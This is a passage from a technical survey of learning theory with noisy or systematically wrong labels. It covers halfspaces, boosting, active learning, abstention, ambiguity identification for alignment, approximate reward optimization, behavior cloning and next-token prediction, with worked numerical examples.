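Learning is easier if the inputs are known to follow a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction). An algorithm can then get within ε of the best halfspace's error in time *n*^O(1/ε²). This is polynomial for a fixed ε, but at ε = 0.1 the exponent is on the order of 100. Tiegel shows that, under the same lattice assumption, no algorithm can run much faster. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) studies the limits for halfspaces whose threshold is zero, assuming LWE is hard.

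**Bounded noise.** In 1988 Robert Sloan asked whether efficient learning was possible under bounded noise, even for rules simpler than halfspaces. For three decades, nobody knew an efficient algorithm for halfspaces that guaranteed even 49% error when the noise never exceeded 1%. The 2019 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues guarantees an error of at most η + ε, measured against the noisy labels, where η is the upper limit on the noise and ε can be made as small as desired.

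It works by minimizing a *convex* function, one shaped like a single valley, so that following the slope downhill leads to the lowest point. For a halfspace with weights *w*, each answer *x* contributes

(err(*w*, *x*) − λ) · |*w* · *x*|,

where err(*w*, *x*) is the probability that the halfspace disagrees with the label of *x*, λ is slightly more than η, and |*w* · *x*| measures how far *x* is from the boundary. The true halfspace disagrees with each label with probability at most η, so its average is negative. The minimizing halfspace must then have a negative average too. It may still do badly overall, but some cutoff must exist beyond which it disagrees with less than a share λ of the labels, since otherwise its average could not be negative. The algorithm accepts the verdicts beyond the cutoff, sets those answers aside and repeats the process on the rest. It outputs a list of halfspaces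 to apply in order.

The guarantee depends on the highest error rate for any type of question, even if that type is rare. The earlier rater mislabels 2% of arithmetic answers and 35% of legal ones. If only 5% of the answers are legal, fewer than 4% of all the labels are wrong, but η is still 35%, so the algorithm may output a rule that disagrees with 35% of the labels.

Later work suggests that efficient algorithms can't do much better. *Classification Under Misspecification* gave the first lower bound for statistical query algorithms. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* strengthened it by showing that efficient algorithms of this kind cannot get their error below a constant fraction of η, even when very few labels are wrong. Both results apply only to statistical query algorithms, but Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic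 Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, extended the limit to every polynomial-time algorithm, assuming that the learning with errors (LWE) problem takes nearly exponential time to solve.

### Boosting

Boosting combines many weak rules, each only slightly better than guessing, into an accurate one. AdaBoost, the best-known method, works as follows:

1. Give every labelled answer the same weight.
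2. Find a weak rule whose weighted error rate *e* is below one half.
3. Multiply the weight of each answer it gets wrong by √((1 − *e*)/*e*), and divide the weight of each answer it gets right by the same number.
4. Return to step 2. At the end, take a vote in which each weak rule counts in proportion to ln((1 − *e*)/*e*).

If every weak rule has a weighted error of 30%, then after 80 rounds AdaBoost's vote disagrees with fewer than one in a thousand of the training labels. This is desirable when the labels are perfect. But if an answer has the wrong label, AdaBoost treats every weak rule that judges it correctly as mistaken and raises the answer's weight. After ten such rounds, the answer weighs about 4,800 times as much as a correctly labelled one that the rules also judged correctly. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) describes AdaBoost's sensitivity to random noise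 as well documented.

Long and Servedio proved in 2008 that other boosters share AdaBoost's problem. AdaBoost in effect minimizes the average of e^(−*m*), where *m* is the vote's score, counted as positive when it agrees with the label and negative when it doesn't. Other boosters use other decreasing convex functions, called *convex potentials*. As *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) recounts the theorem, for any such potential and any rate of random noise between zero and one half, there is a learning task that is easy with perfect labels, but on which minimizing the potential with noisy labels gives no useful accuracy.

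An example with four answers, modelled on their proof, shows how this happens. The correct label for all four is "good". Each answer's score is a weighted sum of two features, and a positive score means "good". The table gives the scores that minimize AdaBoost's potential when 10% of the labels are flipped at random.

| Answer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.27 |
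| B and C | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Using feature 1 alone would get all four right, but the minimizing weights, 1.27 and 2.01, get B and C wrong. A high score for A produces a very large loss whenever A's label has been flipped, so the weight on feature 1 stays small. Raising the weight on feature 2 still reduces the average loss, because the loss on D falls by more than the losses on B and C rise. With perfect labels, nothing limits the weight on feature 1, and every score ends up positive.

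Many later papers cited the theorem as proof that convex potentials cannot handle noise. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) instead attributes the failure to the model class, since the rules in the theorem are all weighted sums. The example of the four answers supports this explanation. A decision tree could score each distinct answer separately, and minimizing the same potential would then give every answer a score of ½ ln 9, or about 1.1, so all four verdicts would be correct. The linear class contains a rule that gives the correct verdicts, but none that gives the scores that minimize the potential on noisy labels. Random noise therefore makes the linear class misspecified, although it was not misspecified without noise. A richer class can fix this, but usually needs more data.

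Other repairs are possible. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* reports experiments in which a booster with a non-convex potential is less affected by noise. AdaBoost's weighted error rates are also averages, so a learner that knows the noise rate could apply Kearns's correction to them. Using a convex loss whose minimizer is not changed by random noise is less promising, because *The perils of being unhinged* shows that minimizing one such loss can produce a classifier no better than guessing, even on clean data.

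Agnostic boosting drops the assumption that the noise is random. The weak learner must achieve a fixed fraction γ of the best rule's advantage over guessing, minus a small allowance. If the best rule agrees with 80% of the labels and γ is 0.1, the weak learner has to agree with about 53%. *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (2025) reduced the number of labels needed, with a bound that improves as the best rule fits better, but left open how to do this efficiently. Earlier efficient methods needed at least 1/(γε) times as many labels as necessary, which is 1,000 times as many for γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (2026) nearly removes this excess and runs in polynomial time when the other parameters are fixed.

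Boosting therefore transfers well to the agnostic setting if a weak learner exists. For halfspaces, Daniely's and Tiegel's results imply that no efficient weak learner exists, because they rule out doing even slightly better than guessing.

### What the negative results assume

Some of these limits are theorems outright, while others depend on conjectures that someone could refute.

| Negative result | Which learners it covers | Unproved assumption |
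|---|---|---|
| Parity, random noise | statistical query algorithms | none |
| Parity, random noise | all | this is itself the conjecture |
| Boosting, random noise | minimizers of a convex potential over weighted votes | none |
| Halfspaces, adversarial noise (2006) | those that must output a halfspace | P ≠ NP |
| Halfspaces, adversarial noise (Daniely) | all | random and nearly solvable lists of parity equations are hard to tell apart |
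| Halfspaces, adversarial noise (Tiegel) | all | problems on general lattices take nearly exponential time |
| Halfspaces, bounded noise | all | LWE takes nearly exponential time |

AI systems overturned or weakened several hardness assumptions in late 2026. On October 26, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. Szeider notes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that this removes the basis for every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis or its stronger form. None of the results in the table assumed either. The new algorithm is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial, so it doesn't affect P ≠ NP. Szeider calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

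The assumptions about LWE and lattices require more than the absence of a polynomial-time algorithm. An attack that took 2^(*n*^δ) steps, for some δ below 1, could violate them. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an attack on general LWE that takes 2^Θ(*n*/ln ln *n*) steps. This is less than exponential, but *n*/ln ln *n* eventually exceeds *n*^δ for every δ below 1, so the attack does not violate the assumptions. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), an exposition written largely by ChatGPT, builds on OpenAI's refutation. Its attacks do not violate the assumptions either, because their exponent is about *n*/√(log *n*) in favourable cases.

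On November 30, Anthropic published a much faster attack, among other lattice results that one of its models had found. The attack is a quantum algorithm whose running time is only slightly more than polynomial, *n*^O(log *n*) in the simplest cases. It applies to structured lattices, which have special algebraic properties that make encryption more efficient (Ryan, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, 2026). The halfspace results rely on general lattices and ordinary LWE, which lack that structure. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattice systems, quantum or otherwise, and that some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case that these systems are secure.

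## Theorems on learners that choose their questions or abstain

The theorems so far concern learners that take whatever labels arrive. A learner that chooses which answers the overseer rates may need far fewer labels, and one that is allowed to decline to judge an answer can sometimes avoid mistakes entirely. The noise-free theorems about both kinds of learner rely on the *version space*. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines this as the set of rules in the hypothesis class that classify the whole training sample correctly. The learner discards every rule that contradicts a label, so one wrong label permanently removes the true rule.

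### Finding one threshold among 1,000

Suppose every answer has a quality score from 1 to 1,000, with the scores spread evenly. The true rule is "good if the score is at least *t*", for some whole number *t* in that range, so the version space starts with 1,000 rules. The learner asks for the label of an answer that scores 500. If the label is "good", *t* is at most 500, and if it is "bad", *t* is at least 501. Either label eliminates half of the rules, and ten questions chosen this way leave only one.

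Now suppose each label has a 5% chance of being wrong. All ten are right with probability 0.95^10, or 60%, so the search goes wrong about 40% of the time. A mistake on the last question moves the threshold by only one place, but an early one can move it much further. If *t* is 301 and the overseer wrongly calls the first answer bad, the learner then considers only thresholds from 501 up. The overseer correctly labels the other nine answers "good", and the search ends at 501, which wrongly rejects a fifth of all answers. The learner cannot detect the mistake, because each question divides the remaining rules and either label fits some of them.

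Asking each question five times and taking the majority cuts the chance of a wrong verdict from 5% to 0.12%. The whole search then fails about 1% of the time, but needs 50 labels instead of ten. These figures assume independent errors. If the overseer is consistently wrong about 5% of the answers, the search still fails 40% of the time.

Asking different questions can help when repeating the same question doesn't. The learner could ask once about each answer from 498 to 502 instead of five times about the answer that scores 500. If the false views are scattered, the majority is about as reliable as with independent errors, except close to the threshold, where a mistake shifts the learned threshold by only a few places. The learner could also test its final rule on 100 random answers. The rule with threshold 501 would disagree with about 23 of the labels, and the true rule with about 5.

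Suppose the answers scoring 301 to 500 all share a writing style that the overseer dislikes, so the overseer calls every one of them bad. Neither check detects this error, because the labels fit a threshold of 501 perfectly.

### Active learning without noise

Binary search is the usual example of *active learning*, in which the learner chooses which answers get labels, typically from a large pool of unlabelled ones. As Wang and Dughmi (2026) recall in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, binary search finds a threshold with error ε using on the order of log(1/ε) labels, while a learner that gets labels for random answers needs about 1/ε. Going from 1% error to 0.1% takes ten times as many labels if the answers are random, but only three or four more with binary search.

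Perfect labels don't guarantee savings like these. If each rule in the class calls just one of *n* answers good, a "bad" label removes only one rule, and the learner may have to ask about nearly all *n* answers. Wang and Dughmi recount a 2015 theorem by Hanneke and Yang that a pool allows exponential savings exactly when the class's *star number* is finite. The star number is the size of the largest set of answers for which the class has one rule and, for each answer in the set, another rule that differs from the first on that answer and no other in the set. It is 2 for thresholds but infinite for halfspaces with two or more features.

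A learner allowed to write its own questions can do better than one limited to a pool. Wang and Dughmi show that, with two features, it can again learn a halfspace with about log(1/ε) labels. However, Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006) warn in *Agnostic Active Learning* that hired humans struggle to label synthetic examples, so such a learner may get more wrong labels.

### Active learning with noise

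Balcan and colleagues describe most active learning strategies as noise-seeking, because the most informative questions are often about borderline cases, where labels are least reliable. Also, when no rule fits every label, a rule that does badly on the learner's questions may still be the best overall, because those questions are not a random sample.

Their algorithm, A², was the first to handle arbitrary noise. It works in rounds:

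1. Draw random answers from the *region of disagreement*, where the surviving rules don't all give the same verdict, and get labels for them.
2. Use the labels to calculate a lower and an upper bound on each rule's disagreement rate in this region.
3. Discard a rule only if its lower bound is above some other rule's upper bound.
4. When the region has shrunk by half, start again inside the smaller region with fresh labels.

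The algorithm stops when the remaining rules can't differ by enough to matter. It never needs many more labels than a comparable learner that gets labels for randomly chosen examples. It draws fresh answers in every round, so if the pool is large, scattered persistent errors affect it no more than random ones do.

For thresholds, A² still needs only a logarithmic number of labels if the best rule disagrees with the labels at a rate η below ε/16. With a target of ε = 1%, that means fewer than one wrong label in 1,600. The requirement is this strict because the wrong labels may lie close to the threshold. If 1% of all labels are wrong and they all fall in a region containing 4% of the labels, a quarter of the labels there are wrong. Once η exceeds ε, the guaranteed upper bound on the number of labels rises to about η²/ε².

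Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, proved that no algorithm can avoid needing this quadratic number of labels in general. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, explain the argument with a single answer, which the overseer calls good with probability either 51% or 49%. The learner needs about 6,800 labels to identify the right probability 95% of the time, and choosing questions doesn't help because there is only one to ask.

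A learner can need just as many labels even when the overseer labels every answer correctly and consistently. Suppose the class contains only the rules "always good" and "always bad", and 51% of answers are good. The learner still needs about 6,800 labels to tell which rule is better. Misspecification alone, meaning that no rule in the class is right about every answer, can therefore remove the exponential reduction in labels that active learning offers.

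Bounded noise does much less harm. If the true rule is in the class, Kääriäinen found that active learning needs about as many labels as it does without noise. *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) finds that the two label counts differ by constant and logarithmic factors, but that richer questions lose much of their value under noise. For example, a learner can show the overseer a batch of answers and ask for a bad one. With perfect labels, the reply "there are none" means that every answer in the batch is good. If the overseer misjudges 5% of answers, there is a 99.4% chance that they will think at least one answer in a batch of 100 good ones is bad.

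| Assumption, for thresholds | Random labels | Chosen labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels, true rule in the class | 1/ε | log(1/ε) |
| Bounded noise, true rule in the class | 1/ε | log(1/ε) |
| Best rule disagrees with a share η of labels, η above ε | η/ε² | η²/ε² |

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

Much of the later work studied how much of the advantage remains in the agnostic setting. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) sums up earlier results as showing that active learning cannot, in general, do significantly better than passive learning there. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proved that some advantage remains for every class. Choosing questions multiplies the main term in the number of labels by a factor proportional to the best rule's error rate, so if that rate is 5%, the main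 term falls to about a twentieth, up to a constant. Unlike with binary search, though, reducing ε from 1% to 0.1% still multiplies the main term by 100.

A learner can avoid the quadratic growth in questions by accepting less accuracy. The algorithm in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) only guarantees an error proportional to η, but it needs at most about log|*H*| times as many questions as the best possible method, a factor of roughly 14 for a million rules. An overseer who is wrong 5% of the time could train a rule with relatively few questions if an error of several times 5% is acceptable.

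Noise also led researchers to give up version spaces. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) calls them brittle and presents an algorithm that doesn't keep one. The algorithm asks about each answer with some probability and weights the label by one over that probability, so that the kinds of answers it seldom asks about aren't underrepresented. A run of misleading labels can make the true rule look bad for a while, but later labels can correct this.

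### Declining to judge an answer

In El-Yaniv and Wiener's noise-free theory, the learner judges an answer only if all the rules in the version space agree on it, and otherwise abstains. The true rule is in the version space, so any judgment the learner makes is certain to be correct, which is more than Valiant's criterion requires. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other learner with this guarantee can judge more answers.

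The drawback is that the learner declines some answers. For thresholds, after 300 random labels, it declines only those that score between the best answer labelled bad and the worst labelled good, which is about 0.7% of answers on average. For finite classes in general, the share it declines is guaranteed to be at most on the order of (|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / *m*. This bound grows with the number of rules rather than its logarithm, and El-Yaniv and Wiener show that some classes come close to it. With a million rules, getting the share down to 1% could take on the order of 100 million labels, compared with 1,700 for an ordinary learner to reach a 1% error rate. For halfspaces, the learner must decline everything under some distributions of inputs.

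When the share of inputs the method declines to classify shrinks quickly, the method also yields an active learner, which requests labels only for the inputs it would decline. *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2012) uses this link to prove that an active learner can learn halfspaces with exponentially fewer labels than a passive one when the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussians. The proof covers only the realizable setting, where some classifier in the class labels every input correctly.

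One wrong label removes the certainty. With many labels on randomly drawn examples, some will probably contradict the wrong one, leaving no rule in the version space and revealing that an assumption has failed. The ten labels of a binary search can't contradict each other, since each question is about something the earlier labels left open. Choosing questions saves labels by avoiding this overlap, but that also removes a way of noticing errors.

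For the agnostic setting, El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, replace the version space with a larger set. The learner finds the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, keeps every rule that does almost as well, and judges an answer only if all of these agree. For *m* labels and VC dimension *d*, "almost as well" means within

4√(2(*d* ln(2e*m*/*d*) + ln(8/δ)) / *m*).

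The guarantee is also weaker. With high probability, the learner does as well as the best rule in the class on the answers it judges, but that rule may be wrong.

With *d* = 1 and δ = 0.05, this allowance is 23 percentage points for 10,000 labels and 2.6 points for a million. If the overseer flips 5% of labels at random, a threshold learner with a million labels still declines about 6% of answers, compared with about two in a million with perfect labels and the noise-free method. The declined share shrinks toward zero only under further conditions on the noise and the class, which random noise and thresholds meet.

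Abstention gives less protection against systematic error, and more data can make this worse. Suppose the class contains only the two rules from the false-citation example, where the true rule disagrees with 10% of the labels and the rival with none. With 10,000 labels, the 10-point gap is within the allowance, so the learner keeps both rules and abstains on answers with false citations. With a million labels, the gap exceeds the allowance, so the learner discards the true rule and approves all of those answers.

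Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is often computationally hard, so El-Yaniv and Wiener tested an approximation. For each new answer, it retrains a linear classifier while forcing it to reverse its verdict on that answer. If the fit to the training data barely gets worse, the method declines to judge. They compared this with the common practice of declining to judge answers near the classifier's boundary, using six medical data sets and 100 training examples at a time. The new method did better on five data sets and about equally well on the other. On a diabetes data set, the common practice never got below 8% error, however many cases it declined, while the new method's error fell to zero as it declined more.

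Letting the learner abstain can also restore the reduction in labels that active learning loses to noise. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy set the penalty for abstaining slightly below the average error of a random guess, for example at 0.49 instead of 0.5. For the single answer that the overseer calls good 51% or 49% of the time, the learner can abstain without requesting any labels. For thresholds and some other classes, the number of labels grows only with log²(1/ε), even when no rule fits the data. But the bound also contains a factor of 1/*p*², where *p* is the difference between 0.5 and the penalty. At a penalty of 0.49 that factor is 10,000, so the method reduces the number of labels only when ε is very small or *p* is larger. Somebody else then has to judge the answers on which the learner abstained, and if the overseer is the only expert available, those are the answers on which the overseer's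 labels are closest to coin tosses.

### Test answers that an adversary picks

A deployed system may face answers very unlike its training data. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser, 2020) lets an adversary choose the test answers. The learner trains a rule *h* on labelled answers and also receives a batch of unlabelled test answers. It then looks for another rule in the class that agrees with *h* on the training answers but differs from it on many of the test answers. When it finds one, it declines to judge the test answers on which the two differ, and it repeats the search on the rest until it finds no such rule. If the labels are perfect and the true rule is in the class, *h* can't be wrong on many of the remaining test answers, because the search would have found the true rule. The learner also declines few answers of the kind it was trained on.

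When some labels are wrong, the search must also include rules that differ from *h* on some training answers, and the guarantee weakens. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong, in a pattern that some rule in the class fits. They might all lie in a region that holds 10% of ordinary answers, where they make up 10% of the labels. If the adversary takes every test answer from that region, the learner must either accept errors on 10% of them or decline 10% of ordinary answers. By the same reasoning, a share η of wrong labels can force the learner to accept errors on about √η of the test answers or decline about √η of ordinary answers, and √η is far more than η when η is small.

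A later version by Kalai and Kanade (2021) drops the assumption that some rule is perfect and adds a fixed penalty for each abstention. Its bound is the usual agnostic bound plus that penalty times the statistical distance between the training and test distributions.

### Ambiguity identification in alignment

Some alignment researchers have proposed using learners of this kind to decide when an AI system should consult a human. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the problem *inductive ambiguity identification*. Its example is a parable about a neural network that the US army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photos of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network learned to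 judge brightness. Taylor and colleagues want a system that would notice that both tank type and brightness fit the photos, and ask the user which one they meant. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a MIRI talk about the agenda, presents this problem, out of six, in technical detail.

The main formal model is "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008. Inputs may arrive in any order, even one an adversary picks. The learner gives a verdict only when all the rules that fit the labels so far agree. Otherwise it says "I don't know" and receives a label. It must never be wrong, and it must keep its "I don't know" answers within a fixed limit. With 1,000 candidate thresholds that limit is 999, because each label might remove only one rule. An online learner that may make mistakes can instead follow the majority of the remaining rules,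 and it is wrong at most nine times.

Taylor and colleagues write that KWIK learning makes "a strong realizability assumption", meaning that one rule in the set must be correct, with probabilities that are always well calibrated. This allows for random noise, since a rule can assign 95% probability to the overseer calling a certain answer good. But if no rule is correct, the right one may be missing from the plausible set, so agreement among the plausible rules doesn't show that their answer is right. Taylor and colleagues cite an agnostic version by Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in which the number of labels can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear rules. Efficient KWIK algorithms were known only for simple classes, and they conclude that significant work remains before highly capable systems could use such methods.

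The theorems cover wrong answers from the human less fully. The human is described as supplying "the correct label" whenever the learner asks. Suppose the learner is unsure whether tank type or brightness matters, and asks about a bright photo of an American tank. If the human mistakes the tank for a Soviet one, the learner discards the tank-type rule. Only the brightness rule is left, so the learner never asks again and labels every American tank photographed in sunshine as Soviet. If the mistake was a slip, the learner could avoid this by keeping each rule until the evidence against it is strong, though it would have to ask more questions. This would not help if the human misidentifies that model of tank every time.

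Taylor and colleagues would like a learner that flags its predictions when none of its rules can model the world well. They also suggest replacing the set of rules with a single probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions. This could give guarantees as long as the distribution is a mixture with a good distribution as one component, a weaker form of the assumption that the set of rules contains the true one.

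UK AISI says it knows of no prior work on the related question of whether a method for overseeing AI systems can abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee bounded regret. It also notes in its agenda that when a system declines hard inputs, its responses to them drop out of the training data, so the overseer has fewer chances to correct it where it is least reliable. The theorems above mostly do not account for this drawback.

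## Theorems on long action sequences and on optimizing a learned score

The learners described so far only judge answers, and a wrong judgment on one answer has no effect on the next. Many AI systems also act on what they have learned, either by picking the answer that looks best or by taking a long series of steps, each of which changes the situation for the next. A small error can then grow, sometimes even when every label is correct.

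### Searching for the best answer

Suppose a learner has to find the best answer in a huge collection. Labels are now numerical scores, and the learner may ask for the score of any answer. Each answer has *d* features, and its score is a weighted sum of them, with weights the learner doesn't know. If this is exactly true and the labels are perfect, the learner can get the scores of *d* suitable answers and solve *d* linear equations for the weights. It can then calculate every other score. With 10,000 features it needs 10,000 labels, however many answers there are.

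Now suppose the weighted sum is only accurate to within ε for each answer. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) showed that reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, can then require exponentially many trials. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) adapted the argument to the simpler problem of choosing one answer.

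The argument uses a needle-in-a-haystack problem, in which one answer scores 0.05 and all the others score 0. The features of each answer form a vector of length 1, and any two of these vectors are nearly at right angles. In *d* dimensions there is room for exponentially many such vectors. If the weights are 0.05 times the features of the good answer, the weighted sum is 0.05 for that answer and close to 0 for all the others, so it is accurate to within ε everywhere. But the same features would fit just as well if any other answer were the good one, so they don't help the learner find it. The learner has to check answers one by one, and on average it checks half of them.

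In general, finding an answer within δ of the best can take at least

½ exp( ((*d* − 1)/8) · (ε/δ)² )

labels. Lattimore and colleagues also prove that about 4*d* ln ln *d* labels are enough if δ is above 2ε(1 + √(2*d*)), which is on the order of ε√*d*. For ε = 0.01 and *d* = 10,000, the two results give these figures:

| Required accuracy δ | Labels needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | at least 10^135 |
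| 0.05 | at least 2.6 × 10^21 |
| 0.1 | at least 130,000 |
| 2.85 | at most 89,000 |

If scores run from 0 to 1, the last row is useless, because every answer is within 1 of the best. Guaranteeing an accuracy of 0.1 with 89,000 labels would require the weighted sum to be accurate to within 0.00035.

In the positive result, the learner still uses a linear fit but chooses differently which answers to ask about. An arbitrary set of *d* answers can magnify small errors enormously, for instance when two have almost the same features. Lattimore and colleagues use a classical theorem on the design of experiments to choose a set that magnifies errors by at most √(2*d*), then fit the weights by least squares. With this change, the noise-free method still works under noise, but its guarantee is weaker.

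Wrong labels do the same kind of damage. If the overseer's scores are off by up to β, the bound on the error of each predicted score becomes ε + (ε + β)√(2*d*). The haystack example also works with perfect features and a slightly inaccurate overseer. Let the true scores be exactly the weighted sums, so that every answer except the best one has a score slightly above or below zero, and let the overseer report any score between −0.01 and 0.01 as 0. This overseer is never off by more than 0.01, but the learner receives only zeros until it happens to try the best answer, and getting within 0.04 of the best score can take about 10^21 labels instead of 10,000. Asking for the same label again doesn't help, because the rounding is a persistent error.

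Random noise in the scores is much less harmful. Over *n* rounds of choosing an answer and seeing its noisy score, Lattimore and colleagues bound the learner's total shortfall by a constant times

√(*dn* log(*nk*)) + ε*n*√*d* log *n*,

where *k* is the number of answers. Per round, the part due to random noise shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, while the part due to misspecification doesn't.

The same features would cause no trouble in ordinary prediction. Lattimore and colleagues note that if answers arrive at random and only the average squared error counts, ε adds ε² to that error, with no factor of *d*. In the haystack, a learner that predicts 0 for everything is almost always right. The difficulty arises because the learner must be right about the one answer it picks.

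Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, point out that the haystack's features are useless because someone could generate them without knowing any scores. They add that when a small number of features gives a small error, the features must carry information, and learning is efficient. Du and colleagues had already argued that almost any random features produce a hard case, and that the last layer of a modern neural network has a very large *d*. Training normally gives a network informative features, so the haystack is a pessimistic model of it, but a good fit doesn't prove that the features are informative. With a million answers, 10,000 random features can fit a single needle with a score of 1 to within about 0.11, whichever answer is the needle.

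Sequences of actions make the problem worse. Du and colleagues use a tree in which the learner turns left or right at each of *H* steps and only one endpoint has a reward. Even a learner that knows the tree's whole layout can need exponentially many attempts in *H* if its features predict the value of each turn only approximately. If the features predict these values exactly and nothing in the environment is random, a polynomial number of attempts is enough. In Lattimore and colleagues' version for reinforcement learning, where a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*, the error bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99.

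### Copying an expert over many steps

A learner can avoid the search if an expert shows it what to do. In *behavior cloning*, the expert (here, the overseer) demonstrates a task, and the learner treats each step as a labelled example, with the situation as the input and the expert's action as the label.

Suppose the resulting clone picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, measured in the situations that the expert gets into. There are *T* steps, and each is worth up to one point. If the steps were separate questions, the clone would lose about ε*T* points. But as *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains, a single mistake can lead to situations that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes are likely. In the worst case, the clone never recovers:

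1. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is at most ε.
2. That mistake costs at most the points for step *t* and all later steps, which is *T* − *t* + 1.
3. Adding this up over all steps gives ε(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2.

For ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, the clone can lose about 5 points, compared with 0.1 if the steps were separate questions. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that this quadratic growth can occur even in an environment with only three situations.

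One repair, an algorithm called DAgger, lets the learner act and has the expert label each situation it reaches with the right action. If the expert could recover from any single mistake while losing at most μ points, the loss falls to about με*T*. However, the expert has to give correct labels in situations they would never have got into themselves.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain demonstrations can be enough. They assume that the expert's policy (the rule for choosing actions) belongs to the learner's class and always picks the same action in the same situation. The learner trains by minimizing the *log loss* rather than the number of wrong actions. The log loss is −ln of the probability the learner gave to the expert's action, summed over all steps.

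Their proof looks at whole episodes. Until the clone and the expert first disagree, they are in the same situations, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in an episode is the same whichever of them is acting. The error on the expert's demonstrations therefore carries over to the clone's own attempts without growing. If an episode is worth at most *R* points in total, then with probability at least 1 − δ the clone loses at most

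8*R* ln(2|Π|/δ) / *n*

points, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and *n* the number of demonstrations. For a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 1.4% of *R*, whether an episode has 100 steps or 100,000.

This requires one policy to cover all the steps, as in a language model. If the learner has a separate rule for each step, ln|Π| grows with *T*, and the loss is again quadratic in *T* when every step earns points. If the expert acts partly at random, the loss shrinks with 1/√*n* instead of 1/*n*, and in the worst case the learner needs on the order of *T*² demonstrations.

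### Next-token prediction when no model fits

Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers train them with the log loss, so training them on human text is a form of behavior cloning. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where no model in the class matches the process that produced the text.

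Distance here is squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never produce the same text. If the model class contains the true process, the trained model's distance from the truth shrinks with more data, and the length of the text doesn't matter. If the best model in the class is at distance ε² from the truth, next-token prediction may return one at a distance on the order of ε²*H* for texts of *H* tokens. For ε² = 1/10,000 and 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.1.

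Faulty demonstrations can produce this situation even if the class contains the true process. If someone alters one text in 10,000, the training data come from a slightly different distribution, which may lie outside the class at a squared distance of up to about 1/10,000 from the true process. The log loss can also fail completely, because a single altered text that the true process would never produce gives the model of that process an infinite loss. The learner then rejects that model, as a version-space learner would.

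Rohatgi and colleagues show that a statistical method called the ρ-estimator avoids the growth with *H*. It compares each model with every rival and uses a bounded function in place of the logarithm, so one surprising text has limited influence. The distance then stays within a constant factor of the best possible at any length. But the method has to find the model whose strongest rival has the smallest advantage over it, which is impractical for a large class of models.

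A version that needs less computation trains ordinary models on separate parts of the data and uses the ρ-estimator only to choose among them. This still uses next-token prediction and makes it more reliable, but the factor of about *H* remains. No method that adds up a separate loss for each token can do better in the worst case, although the best model in the example that proves this is at a distance of only 2^(−*H*).

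Computation is again an obstacle. For a simple class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn when one of them is correct, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant, assuming that learning parity with noise is hard enough. If there are only two possible tokens, another algorithm, which learns blocks of *K* tokens at a time, reduces the factor to *H*/*K*, but the computation it needs rises steeply with *K*. So learnability carries over to the misspecified setting, but the efficient algorithm loses the guarantee it has when one of the models is correct.

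### Picking the highest of many scores

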